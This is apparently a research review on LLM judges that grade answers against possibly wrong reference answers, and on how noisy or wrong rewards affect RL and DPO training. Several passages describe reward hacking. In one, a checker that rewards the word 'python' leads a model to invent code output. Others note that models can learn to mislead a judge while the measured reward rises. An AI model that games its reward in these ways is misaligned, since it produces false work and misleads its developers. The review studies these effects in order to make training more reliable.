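A judge does not always improve the reward by overriding the reference. Suppose a developer has updated the reference to say that Deep Research Bench has 169 tasks, but the judge was trained on the older figure of 89. If the judge relies on its training instead of the reference, it will reject a candidate that gives the current number.

The FreshQA results suggest that judges override the reference less often when facts change quickly. The drop in accuracy was small on questions about fast-changing facts and larger on questions about stable ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges hold weaker beliefs about things that change. That helps if the reference is current, but it also makes judges less likely to reject an outdated one. Judges override the reference most on stable, well-known facts, which a strong model writing a reference is presumably least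 likely to get wrong.

Sometimes the judge's own knowledge leads to a fairer grade. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which graded answers against a single reference. The check found one error, on the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The candidate correctly said that the two characters have no names, but the reference was based on a different reading of the question. Gemini ignored the reference and accepted the answer. The judge applied its references reliably, with a 97% success rate, but the check didn't test false references.

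### Prompts that forbid checking

Some developers tell the judge not to use its own knowledge. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) includes the sentence "Do not rely on external knowledge." A large Nvidia model labeled about a million answers using this prompt, and a small grading model was then trained on them. If a reference was wrong, a label that followed the rule would have trained the small model to accept the same mistake. The labels agreed with human evaluators 97.5% of the time on a sample of 3,212 annotations, so the approach worked well for the multiple-choice, reading and mathematics questions in the study.

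Such a rule exists because comparing two answers is easier than working out which one is true. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges with and without a reference answer on 2,000 answers to reasoning problems, half of them correct. Qwen3 32B judged 95.80% of the answers correctly with the reference and 78.90% without it. Eleven of twelve judges did worse without it.

References also help when several judges vote. *JuryProbe* (2026) tested a panel of three judges on 190 claims that had been altered to be false. Without references, the judges unanimously accepted 10 of the claims, but with trusted references they unanimously accepted none. These references were sound, as were most of those in *VerifyBench*. Model-written references bring the same benefit only to the extent that they are correct.

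Lee and colleagues tested a stricter version of the rule on GPT-4o. The prompt included a warning that the reference might differ from the judge's own knowledge and the instruction "Do NOT use outside knowledge, web access, or personal beliefs". On SciQ, the drop in accuracy shrank from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random swaps, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. The stricter wording therefore mainly reduced the judge's resistance to absurd references. With an older grading prompt, the drops were 74.3 and 44.0 points, so how closely the same judge follows the reference can depend heavily on how a developer words the task.

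A developer can also tell the judge to check for itself. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, told judges to begin by "independently solving the user question" and then compare the result with both the reference and the candidate. But the reference was the judge's own earlier answer, so the judge might well repeat its mistake when it solved the problem again. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, this method beat judging without a reference only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues warn that a wrong reference of this kind can lead the judge to penalize a correct answer.

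### Giving the judge retrieved facts

A judge can look up the facts instead of relying on the reference or its memory. In the short-answer experiment in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, retrieved facts roughly doubled the scores judges gave to correct answers that contradicted the references.

Some of the references in that study were out of date. One question asks for the largest city in Ohio, and the stored answer is Cleveland, although Columbus is now larger. A judge whose prompt told it to use "only the supplied evidence" had only the list of references, and it gave "Columbus" a score of 0.

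The paper's own grader, FactForm, gets facts from Wikipedia in three steps:

1. A model reads the question and writes up to three search queries. It doesn't see the candidate's answer, so the answer can't influence the search.
2. A model turns the retrieved passages into a short note, or records that they don't settle the question.
3. The judge fills in a form about the answer, the references and the note, and a program converts the form into a score.

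FactForm gives full marks to an answer that matches a reference without consulting the note. The note decides the score only when the answer doesn't match. The judge also looks for a false statement about the very thing the question asks, and finding one multiplies the score by 0.25. Suppose the reference gives the wrong year for a law and the note gives the right one. The form, which makes up 90% of the final score, would then produce these results:

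| Candidate | Score from the form | Score from an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right year | 1.0 | 0 |
| Repeats the wrong year, and the judge notices | 0.25 | 1 |
| Repeats the wrong year, and the judge doesn't notice | 1.0 | 1 |

Retrieval therefore restores the reward for the correct answer, but the answer that copies the reference's error may still get full marks. If so, the two answers tie, and GRPO no longer favors either year. To score the correct year higher, the judge also has to check answers that agree with the reference.

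FactForm had an average error of 0.077 on 998 new answers, 400 of which people labeled for factual correctness. This average weights correct and incorrect answers equally. The best of eight traditional graders, a judge that saw only the references, had an error of 0.112. FactForm still reached 0.087 without the note, so much of its advantage came from other parts of its design. Based on the human labels, an estimated 30% of the answers that the datasets' reference-based labels marked incorrect were factually correct, while about 4% of those marked correct were not.

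Adding the note to an ordinary judge's evidence, without changing its prompt, also helped. On answers that the dataset marked correct, the average error of a judge that only accepts or rejects fell from 0.192 to 0.092, lower than FactForm's 0.244. This is some evidence that retrieved facts can help a judge catch a wrong answer that passes when checked against the reference.

Retrieved facts can introduce their own errors. One question was which number on the Beaufort scale of wind strength equates to a gale. The reference correctly gave 8, but a loosely worded note described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9, and FactForm accepted 9. For 212 of the 998 questions, the passages didn't establish the answer. Wikipedia can also be out of date or contain planted falsehoods.

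FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer with two runs, compared with $0.0008 for a judge that had only the references. At those rates, checking a report with 100 factual claims would cost about 34 cents instead of 8. The difference could be larger, because many claims in a research report need sources that are harder to find than a Wikipedia page.

### Research reports

Judges of long reports can also work from retrieved evidence. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, one prompt has the judge check a narrow factual question against original passages and the text of retrieved pages. The judge may call a claim supported, partly supported or contradicted only if it names the evidence. The prompt also includes the instruction "No model-memory facts" and a rule that failing to retrieve a page doesn't make a claim false. Another prompt then has the judge use this evidence to review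 its earlier score on the relevant criterion.

This rule forbids the judge from relying on memory but lets it check claims, unlike the prompts that limit the judge to the reference. It should reduce mistakes like those that Liu and colleagues found, in which judges treated true facts as fabricated because the facts were missing from their memory. It would also let a judge find that a reference is wrong, as long as the reference doesn't count as evidence.

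*DeepFact* (2026) lets a checker challenge the benchmark it is scored on. Human experts first label the benchmark's claims, which come from research reports. When the checker disagrees with a label, it submits its reasons, and an auditor compares them with the reasons on file for the label. If the auditor accepts the challenge, the label changes before the checker is scored.

In the closest experiment on reports, *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted errors in research agents' candidate reports to test whether judges noticed. One change swapped a selenium compound in a report on crops for one that works differently, and another removed the specific evidence for a general claim. The test shows whether a judge can find a planted error, but not what the judge does when the reference contains the same error.

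To test how errors in a reference report affect a judge, researchers could change a few facts in the report, then have the judge score pairs of candidate reports that differ only in those facts, once with the original reference and once with the altered one. Any change in the judge's preference would show the effect of the planted errors.

The effect could be weaker for reports than for short answers. A short answer usually contains one fact, which is nearly all the judge has to grade, while a report may contain hundreds. In 63.5% of the 52 judging errors that Liu and colleagues examined, the judge had based its decision on features unrelated to the main criteria. Such a judge might not notice a wrong date in either report. The effect could also be stronger, because a judge is less likely to know the specialized facts in a research report than the answers to general-knowledge questions, so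 it has less reason to doubt the reference.

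## Reinforcement learning on wrong answers: what experiments show about training

A judge that follows a wrong reference rewards the false answer to that question. But training covers thousands of questions, and if most of the references are right, the model could still learn to give correct answers. Whether it does depends on how many references are wrong and whether their errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

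### Why unpredictable errors can cancel out

Suppose a claim has two possible versions, one true and one false, and the reference gives the false one with probability e. The judge gives a reward of 1 for agreeing with the reference and 0 for disagreeing. On average, the true version earns 1 − e and the false one earns e. The gap between them is:

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

If one reference in ten is wrong, a true claim gets 0.8 more reward on average than the false one. The gap shrinks to zero when half the references are wrong, and beyond that the false claim gets more reward. But if the errors are spread over many false versions, the true claim can still get the most. For example, if 60% of references give a wrong year but the errors are spread evenly over six years, each wrong year gets 0.1 on average and the right one gets 0.4.

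These are averages over many questions. When the reference for a question is wrong, it pushes the model toward the falsehood every time that question comes up. The errors can cancel out only in what the model learns across questions, such as a habit of checking how old a source is.

### Why predictable errors don't cancel out

Suppose that 10% of the training questions ask for figures that change often, and that 80% of the references for these questions are out of date, while only 5% of the other references are wrong.

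| Questions | References that are wrong | Truth earns | Falsehood earns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing figures (10%) | 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| All others (90%) | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | +0.90 |
| All questions | 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.125 | +0.75 |

Training pushes a model toward giving outdated figures, because the model can easily recognize questions about changing figures and gets more reward for outdated answers to them. Its average reward is 0.935 if it gives the outdated figure on these questions and the truth on the rest, compared with 0.875 if it always gives the true answer. A developer who knew only the overall error rate would expect training to favor the truth.

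### Experiments with random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested random errors on programming problems. They describe the quality of a checker with a number called J:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. For the two-version claim, both rates equal e, so J is 1 − 2e. Their mathematical model of GRPO predicts that accuracy rises when J is positive, stays the same when J is zero and falls when J is negative.

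In one study, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 10,239 Python problems, with some of the checker's verdicts reversed at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
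| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results fit the prediction. The theory also implies that a model trained with random errors eventually catches up with one trained without them, as long as J is positive. The experiment can't confirm this, because it ended after two passes through the data.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and, with probability p, reversed the rewards for a whole group of answers. This reverses every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one. After training without errors, the model averaged 0.890 on 90 held-out problems. Its score was within one percentage point of that when p was 20% or less, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. With so few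 test problems and training runs, the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

The damage was greater when Plesner and colleagues reversed rewards for individual answers, which changes how answers rank within a group. With 10% of rewards reversed, the model's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864.

Both teams drew new random errors each time the model answered a question. An error in a stored reference stays the same, so it recurs on every pass through the data. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't cover such persistent errors.

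### Experiments with wrong reference answers

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained models on reference answers that stayed wrong. The paper responds to *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B seemed to learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. The wrong answers in *Spurious Rewards* were the model's own answers that a program had marked incorrect.

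Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of these answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the program had missed other correct answers because they were in a different form. After checking the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and a program, and inspecting samples by hand, they removed 16.4% of the problems, which left 12,769 with wrong answers.

They then trained the same model on these problems. Compared with training on correct answers, it scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 (a set of 500 mathematics problems), 10.0 points lower on problems from the AIME competition, and 8.5 points lower on problems from the AMC. The average loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all were wrong.

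Even when every reference answer was wrong, the model did better on its first attempt after training than before. It did about as well when Zhu and Kang rewarded it only for putting its answer in a box, so much of the improvement may have come from learning the format. A developer who saw only the rising score could easily conclude that the reference answers were good.

The model's average reward was 149% higher on the wrong answers than on the correct ones. It had produced those wrong answers itself, so it could easily produce them again. A research agent could have the same problem if a closely related model wrote its reference reports, because the two models may make some of the same errors.

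Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that a wrong reference answer teaches the model a falsehood only if the model sometimes gives that answer. If it never does, all its attempts earn the same reward, so the error doesn't mislead it.

Reference answers that the model can't match still waste training questions. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some of the answers with text that the model was unlikely to write. The model averaged 44.5% across six benchmarks when a tenth of the answers were replaced and 36.1% when half were.

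When half the references were wrong during training, the model at first gave more correct answers even to the questions with wrong references, because what it learned from the other questions carried over. Later, it kept improving on the questions with correct references but fell behind on the rest. So the errors were partly averaged out early on, but did more harm as training continued.

Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes people made by accident. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. These errors resemble those in a reference report more than random reversals do, but 62% is probably far above the error rate of a good report.

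### Errors that follow a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors a model could learn to exploit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy.

In another test, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model added the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", it wrote computer code and then invented the code's output.

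To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how good the answers containing a pattern were before training:

C = average advantage, with a correct checker, of the answers that contain the pattern

Rewarding a common pattern with a negative C usually made accuracy collapse. If C was positive, accuracy usually stopped improving too early. Rare patterns with a negative C mostly disappeared during training. For a research agent, the pattern might be relying on old web pages. If the agent already does this often and it usually leads to worse answers, references that reward it could do a lot of harm.

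The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much its errors harmed training. In one test, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct number. Results were worse when it accepted errors in only one direction, either too high or too low, even though it then accepted fewer wrong answers. Outdated figures can also err in one direction, because an old figure for a quantity that keeps growing is always too low.

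A developer may not notice such errors, because the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect which accepted answers are wrong, so the developer needs some independent checks. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker on every tenth training step, models that had stopped improving mostly recovered, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse.

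### How much depends on the model family

Gupta and Joshi report that in *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems.

One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.60% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.80%. The prompt format may also matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that changing it can substantially shift Qwen-Math's score before any training, which changes how large the improvement appears.

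Random rewards can also affect other models, so neither explanation is conclusive. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of text. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included instructions for solving a math problem. Such instructions can bring out skills the model already has, and some of the random rewards then reinforce those skills. A higher score after training on bad references may therefore have little to do with the references.

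Wrong answers also harm some model families more than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without errors, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that how well a model copes with wrong answers depends on what it learned before reinforcement learning. Qwen models coped well in mathematics and science. Once half the answers were wrong, however, Qwen got worse on puzzles about graphs, which are rarer in training data, and Llama got worse in mathematics. Llama's reward during training was nearly the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing them. Further training on mathematical text and worked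 solutions helped Llama cope.

If this also holds for facts, a research agent would resist wrong references best on subjects it already knows well. Research questions often concern obscure or recent subjects, where it would resist them less. The evidence also comes mostly from one model family. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a model, 44 of which used a Qwen model.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

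If a developer knows how often the checker is wrong, a formula can compensate for random errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. The first, called backward correction, needs both error rates:

corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

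If the checker's false positive and false negative rates are both 0.2, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.33 and a reward of 0 to −0.33. A correct answer then earns an average of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 and a wrong one earns an average of 0, the same rewards a perfect checker would give.

Standard GRPO would cancel this correction, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected reward in place of the usual advantage. The method becomes unstable as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

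The second method, forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate. An accepted answer gets a weight equal to that rate, and a rejected answer gets the rate minus 1. With a rate of 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then zero for correct answers and negative for wrong ones, so training pushes the model away from wrong answers.

Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate by having a small model recheck a random sample of answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Four models trained with forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher across six mathematics benchmarks than when trained on the checker's original rewards.

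Neither formula identifies which references are wrong, so repeating a reference's error still gets a higher reward than correcting it. Zhu and Kang tested forward correction with half the reference answers wrong and supplied the true error rates, but it did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO. All five alternatives to GRPO that they tried, including forward correction, scored 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points lower than GRPO with correct answers.

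The formulas also require the two error rates to add up to less than 1. In the example of the changing figures, both rates are 0.8. Backward correction would then divide by −0.6 and reward any answer that disagreed with the reference. That would favor the truth if there were only two possible answers, but a report can disagree with an outdated figure and still be wrong.

Yang and colleagues try to repair the references instead. Their method replaces a reference answer with the model's own most common answer if two conditions hold:

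- The share of attempts that give this answer has been rising during training.
- The same answer was also the most common one earlier in training.

This raised the model's average score from 36.1% to 44.9% when half the reference answers were ones the model was unlikely to give. The average gain across error rates was 3.9% when the wrong answers were ones the model did give.

The method depends on the model's most common answer being right. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used a model's most common answers as references from the start. The model improved at first, then got rapidly worse as more of those answers became wrong. Leaving out the wrong ones kept training stable, but this required knowing the correct answers. If a reference contains an error that the research agent also tends to make, the agent's most common answer will probably repeat it.

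### From mathematics and code to research reports

Mathematics and programming are skills. A model that learns to solve one problem gets better at others, so correct references can make up for wrong ones. Knowing the date of one law, however, is little help in working out the date of another. An agent trained on a wrong date may learn only that one mistake, but correct dates for other laws won't fix it.

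A research agent learns general habits, such as which sources to trust and whether to look for newer figures, so the experiments with patterns are the most relevant here. If reference reports are usually wrong in the same way, the agent can learn a bad habit from them and apply it to new questions.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In most of the mathematics experiments, a single answer decided the whole reward, while one error in a report may affect the reward much less, as in the example with ten claims. Unlike the models in those experiments, a research agent can search for evidence, so it may give the correct answer more often.

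Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment with checklists, a method closer to how developers score reports. Training with reversed criteria lowered a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete checklists did much less damage. A reference report with a few false claims would produce a checklist between these cases, with most criteria sound and a few reversed. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents that carry out long tasks, so the loss of factual accuracy in research reports remains unmeasured.

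## Training with unverified references: the case that imperfect ones still help

The experiments with wrong answers show the harm errors do, but a developer also needs to know whether a model learns more from an unchecked reference than from none. The best evidence that it does comes from Shi and colleagues, who trained two small models using DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 instructions. They don't report checking those answers for factual errors, and both models improved a great deal. But the instructions called for ordinary chatbot answers, not research reports.

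### How the student learns from DeepSeek's answers

1. DeepSeek-V3 answers the 60,000 instructions, at a total cost of about $40.
2. The student, Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5 7B, learns to imitate these answers.
3. The student writes five new answers to each instruction.
4. The student then acts as the judge. It reads two of its own answers beside DeepSeek's and picks the better one. Five answers make ten pairs, so this takes 600,000 comparisons.
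5. The answer with the best record becomes the preferred answer and the one with the worst record becomes the rejected answer. The student trains on these two.

The last step uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and, unlike GRPO, needs no numerical reward. For each pair, training lowers this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(preferred) ÷ p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) ÷ p₀(rejected))])

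Here p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before DPO, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.626.

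Because DPO uses only the best and worst of the five answers, a mistake in the reference matters at this stage only if it changes which answer the judge ranks best or worst. Suppose a law dates from 2024. The judge prefers whichever answer gives the same year as the reference, and decides by clarity when two answers give the same year.

| Answer | Year given | Rank for clarity | Wins if the reference gives 2024 | Wins if the reference gives 2023 |
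|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2024 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2023 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 2023 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 2024 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

With the correct reference, the student learns to prefer A to D, and therefore 2024 to 2023. With the wrong reference, it learns to prefer C to E, and therefore the wrong year. If the judge decided by clarity alone, the pair would be A and E with either reference. A and E both give 2024, so the mistake in the reference would have no effect.

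As in AgentCPM-Report, the student can also pick up its teacher's mistakes during imitation, before any judging takes place.

### A prompt that tells the judge to trust the reference

Shi and colleagues' judge prompt, RefEval, is the answer-key prompt described earlier, which presents the reference as factually correct and instructs the judge to check answers against it. If the judge follows the prompt, an answer that corrects the reference should lose to one that repeats its mistake. Lee and colleagues found that judges usually do follow the reference when the mistake is plausible. The version without a reference also instructs the judge to look for factual errors, but the judge can use only its own knowledge.

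RefEval also discourages content that goes beyond the reference, so an answer can lose for correctly mentioning a later amendment to the law that DeepSeek left out. The same rule protects against invented additions, which a small judge might not recognize. But the rule would work badly for a research agent, whose job is to find information.

These instructions seem to produce much of the benefit. An older prompt describes the reference only as the output of "a strong AI assistant". Adding GPT-4o's references to that prompt raised eleven judges' average agreement with human preferences by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points for Shi and colleagues' own prompts. A developer who weakened the instructions to limit inherited errors might lose much of the gain.

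### Results with DeepSeek's references

Shi and colleagues tested the students on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In both, a strong model compares the student's answers with GPT-4's, and a higher score means the strong model chose the student's answers more often. AlpacaEval leans toward open-ended requests and Arena-Hard toward coding and mathematics.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
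|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these steps | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then DPO without references for the judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, then DPO with references for the judge | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Imitation, then DPO with a separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Giving the judge references raised all four scores, although Qwen's 2.3-point gain on Arena-Hard is small and could be due to chance. The students trained this way did about as well as those trained with ArmoRM, a reward model other researchers built from preference data. The gain was largest on coding and mathematics questions, where a reference often contains the answer.

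Most of what DeepSeek's answers contributed came through imitation. For Llama on AlpacaEval, imitation added 28.9 points, DPO without references for the judge added 13.6, and giving the judge references added another 5.6. The student trained without references for the judge, which scored 67.5, had already imitated all of DeepSeek's answers, so the comparison is not between using references and using none. That student could have learned the same false claims from the answers.

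### Weaker references

Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama training with references written by a weaker model, GPT-4o mini. A developer might expect this change to eliminate the benefit.

| Training | AlpacaEval, DeepSeek-V3 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o mini | Arena-Hard, DeepSeek-V3 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 53.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
| DPO without references for the judge | 67.5 | 42.6 | 53.8 | 41.7 |
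| DPO with references for the judge | 73.1 | 44.4 | 58.7 | 58.3 |

The judge still did better with references than without. But the final AlpacaEval score was 28.7 points lower than with DeepSeek's references, and 25.2 points of that gap already existed after imitation. The judge also changed, because it is the student after imitation, so the drop doesn't measure how far weak references mislead a judge. To measure that, a developer would have to start from the same student and change only the references that the judge reads.

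Oddly, giving the judge references added 16.6 points on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o mini wrote them but only 4.9 when DeepSeek did. The difference is mainly because DPO without references barely helped the GPT-4o mini student. Shi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for this test, so the larger gain may be partly due to chance.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested weaker references without a judge. A model picked out keywords from each reference, and a program rewarded answers for containing the same keywords in the same order. Qwen2.5 3B averaged 9.6 on five benchmarks before training, 31.1 after training with references written by GPT-4o mini, and 28.9 after training with references written by Llama 3 70B. The model that wrote the references also chose the keywords, so the gap between the two trained scores could come from the references or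 the keywords.

A program that scores answers by matching keywords can't correct for a wrong reference. If the keywords for one point are "parliament", "2023" and "fines", but the correct year is 2024, an answer that gives 2024 matches two of the three and scores 0.67 on that point, while an otherwise identical answer that gives 2023 scores 1.

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used an even simpler reward, BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with the reference. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on 1,000 instructions, using references from one model at a time. The average score on four benchmarks was 42.9 with references from o4-mini, 42.4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 41.9 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's it was 34.6, hardly better than the 34.3 before training, probably because of their length. In an earlier test, Gemini's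 references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with, and Claude's 1.6 times. A stronger model's references can therefore be worse for training for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

### When following an imperfect reference pays

Suppose two answers disagree about a fact and one of them agrees with the reference. Suppose also that a small judge picks the right answer 60% of the time on its own, and that the reference is right in 80% of these disagreements. Always following the reference then makes the judge 20 percentage points more accurate, though the judge still rewards a false claim in one case out of five. A judge that is right 85% of the time on its own becomes five points less accurate by following the same reference.

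The tests of judges fit this pattern, although they measure agreement with human preferences, not factual knowledge. With GPT-4o's references, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen2.5 14B's fell slightly, from 83.3% to 82.4%. GPT-4o gained little from its own references (86.8% to 87.6%), and its accuracy fell to 84.6% when it was prompted to pick whichever answer was more similar to its reference.

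Even poor references did no harm on average. When Tulu 2 7B, a small and fairly old model, wrote the references, the accuracy of the judges rose from 71.0% to 73.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 83.2% to 83.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. The small gain for Llama 3.1 70B could still be the net result of many verdicts that the references improved and nearly as many that they made worse.

The gap between student and teacher matters too. DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, well above both students' scores even after training. When such a student contradicts its teacher, the student is probably wrong. This is much less certain when a research agent has just read current web pages and contradicts a report from the year before.

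How well reference-based rewards work also depends on the task. In *ARES* (2026), rewarding similarity to a reference answer gave the highest HealthBench score of the four reward designs tested, 50.13, but the lowest average across all the benchmarks. Training against a judge that has no references is also risky, because the model can learn to mislead the judge, a problem that *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies.

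### Voting over several references

Shi and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the effect of a flawed reference, but only on judges, not in training. In the first, the judge compares the same two answers several times, each time with a reference from a different model, and the majority verdict counts. The references came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

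Across four sets of questions, average accuracy rose from 78.2% with GPT-4o's reference alone to 78.9% with voting. The paper doesn't specify which models' references went into the vote for this comparison. On LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse answers have attractive features that can fool a judge, voting made almost no difference (74.9% without it and 74.8% with it). In a separate analysis, accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five.

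Voting on three references would also triple the number of comparisons, to 1.8 million for the training described above. Putting all three references in one prompt requires fewer comparisons but worked less well. Accuracy was 76.2% when the judge looked for overall similarity to the three and 74.8% when it looked for the best match with any one of them.

The effect of a mistake in one reference depends on how the developer combines the references. If two references give 2024 and one wrongly gives 2023, a majority vote favors 2024. Jiang and colleagues used three references but scored each point in an answer against the reference it matched best. Under that rule, an answer with 2024 should not lose credit, but one with 2023 can still get full marks. Neither rule helps if all three references make the same mistake.

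### Corrections by a human editor

In the second test, an expert revised 23 of GPT-4o's references for the 319 comparisons in LLMBar-Adversarial. The expert, one of the paper's co-authors, worked without seeing the two answers or the human verdict. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 86.8% to 88.4%.

A gain of 1.6 points on 319 comparisons is about five verdicts. All 23 references came from cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so correcting the references reversed roughly a fifth of those mistakes. Most of the rest presumably came from the judge itself.

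Choosing only cases that GPT-4o had got wrong also makes the gain look more reliable than it is. Changing a verdict on these cases could only raise GPT-4o's score, so even a pointless rewording might have helped. The results for other judges are better evidence, because Shi and colleagues didn't choose the cases based on those judges' mistakes. GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each gained between 1.8 and 1.9 points, though they may have found the same cases difficult.

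The paper also contains a discrepancy. Another of its tables lists GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar-Adversarial as 88.9% with its own unedited references. If that figure is right, editing the references did not improve GPT-4o's accuracy.

### Whether the students learned false claims

Shi and colleagues didn't count the false claims in DeepSeek's answers or check how many the students repeated. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard don't provide these counts either, because they measure which answer a judge prefers. A student could gain many points by learning from DeepSeek to write clear, complete answers while also learning some of its mistakes, as long as the judge didn't notice them.

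Chang and colleagues measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, which breaks a long answer into separate claims and checks them. On two of three sets of questions, Qwen2.5 7B gave more accurate answers after training with BLEU than after imitation or training with a reward model. On the third, FreshQA, training with BLEU and with the reward model led to about the same accuracy. This is encouraging because BLEU can't check whether a reference is true. However, people wrote 45.2% of the references in the collection the training examples came from, so the result doesn't show what would happen with references written entirely by models.

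One of their examples shows why this reward can favor accuracy. The question asked for the world's population in 2000. One answer gave 6.1 billion, as the reference did, and got a BLEU score of 0.18. Another gave 6.955 billion and got 0.10, partly because its number didn't match the reference. If the reference had given 6.955 billion, the match would have favored the wrong answer.

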